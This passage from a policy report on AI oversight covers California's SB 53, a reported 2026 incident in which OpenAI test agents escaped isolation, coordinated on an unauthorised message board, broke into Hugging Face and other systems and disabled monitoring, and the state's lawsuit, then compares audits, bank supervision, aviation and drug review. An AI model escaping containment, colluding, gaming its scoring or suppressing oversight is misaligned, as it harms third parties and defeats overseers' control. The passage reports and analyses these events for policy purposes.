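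Incident reports are just as hard to see, because they are confidential and California's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). The public therefore doesn't know whether the Office of Emergency Services received any reports in 2026. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who works on AI, says it is unclear whether developers had to report any of that year's incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). SB 53 defines a reportable incident so narrowly that a developer could repeatedly lose control of its agents without reporting it to the state and still comply with the law.

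By November even the law's supporters in government wanted to change this. The Governor of California's recommendations include wider incident reporting. OpenAI had asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, a year after lobbying against the bill. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who suspects the request could help OpenAI by hindering competitors, the kind of motive Stigler would have looked for. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to want better publicity that month, but a rule can be useful even if the firm asking for it expects to benefit.

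### How much an absence of penalties proves

A simple calculation shows how little we can learn from a year without penalties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that a developer is breaking a rule, and that a developer who breaks it has a 5 percent chance of a public penalty within a year. If the year passes without one, the probability that the developer is breaking the rule becomes

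(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 49 percent.

A clean record is reassuring only if the regulator would probably have caught a violation. When enforcement is weak, a year without a penalty barely changes the probability that a firm has broken the rules. If regulators penalised 80 percent of offenders within a year, a year without a penalty would reduce that probability from about 50 percent to 17 percent.

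In the Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and 12 colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify". Because firms hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also recommend that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

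So far California relies much more on trusting firms than on verifying what they say, since SB 53 provides for neither state testing nor compulsory audits. Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices that will affect how quickly verification improves, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should identify urgent incident reports. A rule on detail might have prevented much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex by requiring OpenAI to define long-range autonomy, and how it would test for it, before the release.

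The report is fairly optimistic about a law that some of its contributors helped to shape. Its list of contributors also illustrates how small the pool of experts is. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of 2026 came to light because the victim noticed it. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI announced the incident on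 21 July.

METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. This motive is less sinister than theft or sabotage, but it is still worrying because the agents caused the damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, without any criminal giving them a harmful one.

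In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the company as having "released" an experimental model, although the AI agents involved had escaped from a test. The error matters a little because much of AI law treats released and internal models differently.

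California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The subpoena brought out a number that months of reading published safety reports had not, and that OpenAI might never have given the public voluntarily.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). When he accepted OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said the concessions he had won would ensure "safety will be prioritized".

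Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which California law defines roughly as a harm or danger to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues in its complaint that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards for testing and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were already escaping and misusing other people's computers.

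*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises other incidents that the state lists to show a wider danger. Agents got into RubyGems, a repository of shared code, and the sites of a German wiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, and took data from Australian government websites. In one case, they gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's most important systems, including the one that stores its passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and some of those agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

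The nuisance claim is essentially Shavell's argument about external harm in legal form. The state argues in its complaint that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. But the claim stretches an old doctrine. California's best-known modern nuisance case concerned lead paint, a physical hazard in people's homes, and took from 2000 to 2019 to settle, for $305 million. OpenAI can argue that its tests have not harmed most members of the public, and the state will have to persuade a judge that the continuing risk is enough.

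Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking the Unfair Competition Law by misleading its users and the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Bonta cites OpenAI's later admission that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company's emails may contain more evidence. Duball cites a New York Times report that staff had raised security concerns months before the break-in, and that executives had pushed for faster testing.

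This claim looks easier for a law office to prove because it mostly requires comparing what OpenAI told the public with what its managers knew, which attorneys general have done with other companies for decades. To win on nuisance, the state may also have to show which safeguards a careful developer would have used, and it would need engineers to do that.

California depends on documents that OpenAI holds. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If that is accurate, even a large state with subpoena power has so far learned how many times OpenAI lost control but little about what happened each time.

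### What the state wants and how OpenAI replied

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the danger, give up profits from the conduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. The order to change its practices probably matters most, but a judge would have to decide what containment is adequate and find someone able to check that OpenAI had built it.

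OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. It also says it has cooperated with Bonta's office and will continue to, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

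The complaint that OpenAI has been singled out is partly fair, since an Anthropic model also entered three organisations' systems without permission. But if the problem is common, the other developers should be examined too. It would help OpenAI's defence mainly if the company could show that it had taken as much care as anyone then knew how to take. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, a claim no court has yet tested.

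In early December the case was still at its first stage. The complaint gives only the state's side, and the state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for facts the state expects to prove later.

Private claimants are also suing over Hugging Face. Duball describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud statute. The suit argues, citing SB 53, that the agents' autonomy is no defence. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI on other grounds, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. Any of these cases could take years to decide, and the models in dispute will be obsolete long before then.

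## Evidence from other industries on inspectors, auditors and delegation

Public oversight of AI is too new for anyone to have measured whether stronger inspection makes developers more careful. Economists have measured how inspection affects firms in banking and pollution control, where historical accidents or deliberate experiments changed the inspections but not the rules. The evidence from aircraft certification and drug approval is weaker, but it covers problems that AI regulators are likely to face, such as relying on a firm's own staff and working to short deadlines.

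### A bank supervisor that lost its staff

In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, moved to Dallas. It was one of 12 regional bodies supervising America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate, and most of the others were clerks or junior assistants. The two remaining field supervisors divided almost 500 thrifts in five states between them.

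Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to study what thrifts did when supervision nearly vanished. Supervisors spend most of their time on banks that already worry them, so simply comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks can make supervision look harmful. The move avoided this problem because the reasons for it were unrelated to how risky the district's thrifts were. Officials chose Dallas for its flight connections, and Arkansas had lost the political influence to stop them. The study covers federally chartered thrifts, which followed nearly identical rules across the country.

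Most of those who left were supervisors, who could judge the quality of a thrift's loans and press its board for changes. A separate staff of examiners, who mainly checked the books for technical compliance, did not shrink as suddenly. But examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent, and many lasted only part of a day. The study therefore measures the loss of supervision and examination together.

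Its method compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (change in the Dallas district) − (change in other districts).

An earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), gives figures that may differ slightly from the published ones. Thrifts had recently become free to make riskier property investments, such as construction loans. These investments' share of thrift assets rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the Dallas district than elsewhere, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The average thrift's net worth was only about 3.5 percent of its assets, so modest losses on the extra loans could have bankrupted many thrifts.

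The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. Excluding accounting items such as goodwill, their capital, which absorbs losses, fell by about 1 percent of assets. With those items included, reported capital improved slightly relative to thrifts elsewhere, so an official who read only the headline ratios would have thought the thrifts were becoming safer.

In early 1986 the other 11 districts lent Dallas 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The gap in risky investments stopped growing when the visitors arrived, although they had no previous knowledge of the thrifts. Largely because of what the visitors found, staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

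Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is less certain than the one for lending, because it assumes the link between risk and failure was the same for thrifts around Dallas as in other districts. Insolvent thrifts in the district also stayed open longer, which made each failure more expensive.

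There is strong evidence that the missing supervisors, rather than the Texan oil and property boom, caused the increase in risk-taking. The results barely change when Texas is excluded. Thrifts in Arkansas took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, although oil mattered equally little in both states. Commercial banks in the Dallas district, which had a different supervisor, did not increase their risky lending in the same way.

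Other banking research has mostly found similar results. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser) found that US banks receiving more supervisory attention held safer loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that stricter supervision during the 2008 financial crisis made banks admit losses and reduced the cost of failures, but could also reduce lending.

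Inspectors' employer and location matter, as well as their number. In a talk at the Hoover Institution, the economist Amit Seru described American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. State supervisors gave the same banks more generous ratings, and more banks failed where the states were more lenient. *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) found that examiners contributed less information of their own to a bank's rating when they worked off-site or more than 50 miles away.

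The finding that some firms take more risk when they know nobody is watching them probably carries over to AI. The episode with the capital ratios is also a warning about disclosure laws, since a developer could publish better safety scores while its precautions got worse. But supervisors knew what a bad property loan looked like and could compare hundreds of similar thrifts, whereas AI evaluators have only a handful of developers to compare and agree far less about what counts as a dangerous result.

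The effect may not be the same size in AI. The government insured thrifts' deposits, so depositors had little reason to watch how their money was used. An AI developer's customers and investors may watch more closely, at least for faults that affect them. The study also measured the effect of a near-total collapse of supervision, so it provides little evidence of how much a testing institute would gain by growing from 30 people to the hundreds recommended in some estimates.

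The comparison is more worrying for AI because its risks can grow faster and be harder to reverse. The extra risk in Dallas built up over two years, and an emergency team still arrived in time to stop it growing. A frontier developer can release several models in two years. Taxpayers could cover the thrifts' losses, but there is no similar remedy for a dangerous model whose weights are public.

### Who pays the auditor

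In the Indian state of Gujarat, many highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether auditors would be more honest if the factories no longer chose and paid them (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59 percent of plants were over it. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Plants also reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000,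 which suggests that some auditors never took the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities, and chance decided which half would get a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
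- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings,

and then averaged the errors for water and for air. An auditor whose readings matched the engineers' exactly scored zero. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit in the second year, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

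Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest people.

Average plant emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this result, and the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

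The regulator had used those penalties, cutting off the water or electricity of nearly 10 percent of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might have achieved much less if officials had ignored them. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, but reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

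The most relevant finding for AI may be that Gujarat's old safeguards worked badly. The state already certified auditors, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could disqualify them for false reports. The Illinois law on frontier models also has safeguards, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Developers that voluntarily invite outside evaluators also choose and pay them. Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient under both arrangements.

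The repeat visits would be harder to copy for AI. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit in milligrams. But competent teams testing whether an AI model could help with a cyberattack can reach different conclusions, because the result depends on how hard they try to bring out the model's abilities. Agreement between them would also prove little if both used a poor test. Some parts of an AI audit, however, are easier to repeat than a pollution reading. Smoke changes from hour to hour, while a second evaluator can run a fixed set of questions on a saved copy of the same model, or check whether the developer ran the tests it promised.

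Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms participated in the first year, whereas a frontier developer could probably get to know every organisation able to examine its models.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do part of the work of certifying an aircraft. These employees know the design better than almost anyone in government, and the agency does not have to hire specialists for every component, but the employees are judging their own employer's product.

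The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending an existing approval, because the aircraft was the twelfth variant of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Before both crashes, the MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

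In its investigation of the 737 MAX, the House committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists among the main factors production pressure, a "culture of concealment" and the conflict of interest of Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA.

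The investigators blamed Boeing for the misclassification of MCAS. Good Morning America quotes their conclusion that playing down the fact that the software was a new system helped Boeing avoid closer scrutiny and additional pilot training. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* explains that Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid the training, because an aircraft that needed no extra simulator sessions was cheaper for airlines to operate and therefore easier to sell.

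The FAA had its own experts, but Plane and Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the agency sometimes overruled them. Hiring more engineers would not have helped in those cases unless managers had listened to them.

The MAX investigation is evidence of how delegation can fail. The regulator concentrated on the parts the firm had classed as dangerous, but the worst danger was in a part the firm had not. None of this shows how much delegation increases the risk of a crash. The FAA also relied on manufacturers' staff for aircraft that flew safely, and nobody can rerun the MAX's certification without delegation. A company determined to hide a problem might have misled government engineers as well. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, accepted that the system could improve but denied that it was broken.

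AI developers make similar decisions, as when OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex needed no extra safeguards. The aviation regulator still had to approve the aircraft, whereas the American state laws don't require any official to agree to a model's release. This goes further than delegation, because the government never had the job to delegate.

Aviation has agreed procedures for classifying failures, but MCAS still ended up in the wrong class. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, complained that Boeing and the FAA had both found the certification "compliant" although 346 people had died. AI has fewer settled procedures, so misclassification is probably more likely. Aviation is close to AI in its number of firms, since only a few companies build large airliners and a regulator can easily come to depend on them for information. But an airliner takes years to develop, while AI developers often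 release a new model within months and can present it as a modest update of the last one.

Governments grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, and a developer could withdraw an AI model from its own servers just as quickly. But the aircraft had kept flying for almost five months after the first crash, because the power to ground it didn't help until officials accepted that the design was at fault.

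### Fees and deadlines for new drugs

Since 1992 pharmaceutical companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to review new drugs by agreed deadlines. In 2008 the FDA aimed to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Reviews became much faster, which helped patients waiting for useful drugs. Researchers still disagree about whether the hurry made drugs less safe.

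The political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with other drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. He counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. He first reported such problems in 14 percent of the deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others. After the FDA pointed out errors, he corrected the figures to 15 and 5 percent and said that the agency's own records also had mistakes.

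The corrected comparison covers 88 deadline drugs and 226 others, so the percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs with problems. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, which is enough to matter with numbers this small. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, re-examined a follow-up study by Carpenter and colleagues. With cleaner data and more control variables, it found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, which is a reason for some caution but does not make the corrections wrong.

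Comparisons of drugs approved before and after the 1992 law are also inconclusive. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted 26.7 new warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the law, and 21.2 per 100 approved before it. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in warnings. Even a clear increase would be hard to interpret, because the types of drug changed over the same period and the FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings.

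Hurried drug reviews can do harm for reasons that have little to do with fees. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that the drugs approved in these surges cause more hospitalisations and deaths. The pattern appears in several countries, with surges before Thanksgiving in America and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. Official deadlines would not produce this pattern, because they run from the date of each application. Reviewers seem to be hurrying to finish pending work before a break, as NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) explains.

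The researchers estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They found no sign that the December drugs were harder to review. They suggest that reviewers favour approval because everyone can see how many drugs they approve, while the harm from a bad drug appears only later.

Fees and deadlines arrived at the FDA together, so these studies cannot separate their effects or prove that industry fees corrupt a regulator. If either did damage, it was probably by rushing the work. Carpenter and colleagues similarly recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times.

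This is fairly reassuring about the fees that New York and Illinois charge frontier developers, which come with no promise of a quick decision. It is less reassuring about testing before release, for which the 2026 federal framework allows the government at most 30 days. Officials who asked for more time with a popular model would face immediate complaints.

Drug reviewers have better evidence than reviewers of AI models, since drug companies must run clinical trials with agreed measures of success. Researchers can also study hundreds of drugs and follow them for years. They may never be able to run a comparable study of AI models, because developers replace most models before anyone could collect that much data. A bad drug can be taken off the market, as can a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but users can copy some other models for free, a problem the FDA never faces with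 drugs.

### Officials who move to and from industry

If bank supervisors go easy on banks that might hire them, fewer supervisors should leave for banking jobs when enforcement is severe. Supervisors might instead become valuable to banks by learning complicated rules, in which case more would leave when enforcement is severe.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested these predictions with about 35,000 online CVs of current and former American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector in periods and states with heavy enforcement, the opposite of what a simple exchange of favours would produce. Lucca and colleagues admit that the test is crude, and it cannot rule out favours in individual cases. The sample also leaves out regulators who did not post a CV online. If supervisors do profit from knowing complicated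 rules, they may still have a bad incentive to make the rules more complicated than they need to be.

The same CVs show how hard it is to keep skilled staff. About 88 percent of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64 percent of those who started two decades later did. People with more education left sooner.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied firms that hired former regulators. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average, and the firms also borrowed less. Fines and other enforcement hardly changed in the two years before and after. This suggests that firms wanted help managing risk, but the researchers could see only public enforcement, so they can rule out only flagrant favours.

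People often move from finance into bank supervision in Europe. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, traced 185 executives on the boards of 13 national supervisors. Almost 40 percent had worked in finance. Appointments generally had little effect on banks' share prices, capital or growth, although the estimates for capital and growth are imprecise. The exception was 19 appointments of people who had once worked for a bank that the authority supervised. Those banks' shares rose briefly, perhaps because investors expected favourable treatment. The share price reaction measures investors' expectations, so it doesn't show whether the supervisors actually favoured the banks.

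The prospect of moving into industry can also help a government recruit. Legal History Blog (2023) describes research on early American bank supervisors, who accepted low pay because the work could lead to a better job at a bank. Agencies complained about losing experienced examiners, but their leaders also thought the banking system gained from having them. CAISI might be able to recruit in the same way.

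The mild results from banking may be too optimistic for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Of 41 European executives who came from finance and had left their boards by 2019, 23 returned to the financial industry, but only one went back to the same bank. An AI evaluator has far fewer possible employers and is likely to have tested models from most of them. But industry experience is probably more useful in AI than in banking, because the technology changes so quickly and much of the knowledge exists only inside the firms. The evidence favours restrictions on handling a former employer's models over a general ban on hiring from industry.

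### Which theories the evidence supports

Becker's account of deterrence has the strongest support. Around Dallas, the chance of detection fell while the rules stayed the same, and thrifts took more risk until inspectors returned. In Gujarat, better detection reduced pollution mainly where the penalties were harshest.

Support for Stigler's theory of capture is more limited. Gujarat's auditors served the plants that paid them, and Boeing's influence over its own certification did great damage. But the banking studies found little sign that supervisors routinely trade leniency for jobs, and the research on drug fees does not show that industry money led to weaker standards. None of these studies tested Stigler's claim that established firms use regulation to keep out competitors.

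Kandrac and Schlusche found that thrifts with more net worth reacted to the loss of supervisors in much the same way as those with less. This gives no clear support to Shavell's judgment-proof problem, even though thrifts with little capital look like a good example of it. The reactions may have been similar because almost all the thrifts had so little to lose. The study also did not test liability law directly.

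The evidence also does not show that expertise alone is enough. The FAA overruled its own specialists. The supervisors who returned to Dallas could press a thrift's board for changes, with removal and cease-and-desist orders from Washington as a last resort. Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a factory's electricity. No study here examined a body without legal powers, such as CAISI or UK AISI.

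## Proposals to give government more expertise

In 1986 the short-staffed bank supervisors in Dallas could borrow 250 trained colleagues from other districts. No government has a similar reserve of people who can examine frontier models, so governments have to hire and train them or rely on experts who work for someone else.

### A statute and a larger budget for CAISI

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, Transformer notes, so a Commerce secretary can rewrite them, as Lutnick did in 2025. An administration can also close an office that has no basis in statute, as the Trump administration did in 2025 with 18F, an in-house team of software specialists.

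Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a legal basis. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

The $20 million is twice the centre's present appropriation but less than the $27 million the president requested. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that bars bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. IFP's full estimate comes to about $454,000 per employee, including all overheads. At that rate, $20 million would pay for about 44 people and $100 million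 for about 220.

A bigger budget won't fill the posts if pay stays low. Congress already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the main banking regulators set their own pay scales because they compete with Wall Street for staff. It could do the same for CAISI. The House bill instead caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap and then withdrew that amendment too. Even a generous pay scale would fall well short of what frontier developers offer, so it would mainly help recruit people who want to work in government but can't quite afford to.

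Secondments, in which a university, a firm or another agency lends an employee for a year or two, are cheaper and bring in recent knowledge. They resemble the "tours of duty" that Kratsios favours. But the people who know frontier models best work for frontier developers. Someone on loan from OpenAI would have a conflict of interest in testing OpenAI's models, and Anthropic would not want that person to see its unreleased ones. An agency can keep such people away from their employer's and its rivals' models, but then they can do little of the most important work. University researchers have fewer conflicts of interest, though most have never examined an unreleased frontier model.

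The main objection to Obernolte's bill is that it would change little. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". No official or developer would have to act on its findings. Supporters can reply that a more secure office could recruit more easily, which seems right after a year in which one director lasted four days. But the same thing could happen again unless Congress also limits the grounds for firing the director.

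A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license private auditors. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Transformer reports that most Democrats found this provision too broad, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in the present Congress. If the override reaches laws like SB 53, the trade looks poor, because the federal government would gain technical capacity but developers would be freed from some of the few duties that anyone can currently enforce against them.

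### Moving CAISI out of NIST

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, points out that NIST builds consensus standards and does not regulate. Its parent department, Commerce, exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with warning people about an American product. Obernolte's bill orders a study of moving the centre to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency within the department. Lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while War knows more about military uses and State knows more about diplomacy.

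Moving the Commerce Department's testing centre to another department would probably matter less than changing the procedure. The department imposed the restrictions on Mythos and Fable, yet the centre had little influence on them. Moving it to the Department of War could even reduce what the public learns, because officials there would probably classify more of the results.

### A new expert agency

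In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new agency with its own powers. Their title adapts the software term "technical debt," which builds up when programmers take shortcuts to meet a deadline and makes each later feature harder to add. Governments accumulate "regulatory debt" when they stretch old laws to cover new technologies. For example, officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's models under a law meant for other purposes, then lifted them within weeks after informal talks.

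The proposed agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. Ramzanali and Lenhart think rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but would be incomplete, because AI depends on data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated.

An agency this broad would be expensive. The Federal Trade Commission, which already handles competition and consumer protection, costs roughly $400 million a year and has little capacity to test models. A broad agency would also be hard to create. Congress has argued for years over a general privacy law without passing one, so tying AI safety to privacy and competition could delay all three. A narrower agency for frontier models might pass sooner, but it would not address most of the "debt".

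*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a deeper problem, the "capability-accountability trap". Regulating complicated technologies requires expert agencies, but expertise makes an agency's decisions hard for judges, legislators and the public to understand. Since 1887, American law has responded by making agencies keep records and give reasons. These requirements have accumulated, and in Caputo's view they now make government harder to understand and less effective. An AI agency that had to defend every test result in court might not finish a case before the developer replaced the model.

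One remedy is to give the overseers technical expertise too. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how the office advised lawmakers on complex technologies. A revived office could not test models on CAISI's scale, but it could help a committee tell whether an agency's explanation made sense.

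Baird would first have a bipartisan commission of legislators, developers and independent experts settle the design, reporting within six months on what government should do and which capabilities it needs. Although six months is quick for planning a new agency, AI develops faster, so Baird also wants Congress to require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews immediately.

### An industry-funded watchdog

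The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that it makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under a government agency's supervision. FINRA examines more than 3,000 brokerages and can fine them or bar people from the business. Its costs exceed $1 billion a year. A similar body for AI could offer market salaries without waiting for Congress to raise federal pay.

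Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body funded mostly by AI developers in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source projects. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public.

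At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. The new body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for hacking, biological threats, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

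The industry's leaders mostly like the idea. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agree on outside testing before release and on a body that can limit access to dangerous systems. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei had suggested a different model about a month earlier, in which the government would supervise AI as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation. But Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

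Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government version, an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, describes it as an attempt to please banks worried about hacking and technology firms that had found the administration's restrictions unpredictable. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what it would test or how the SEC would supervise it. The administration later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort has lost momentum. An order could probably have set up only the voluntary stage, because a compulsory test for every model would need a law.

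### What FINRA's record suggests

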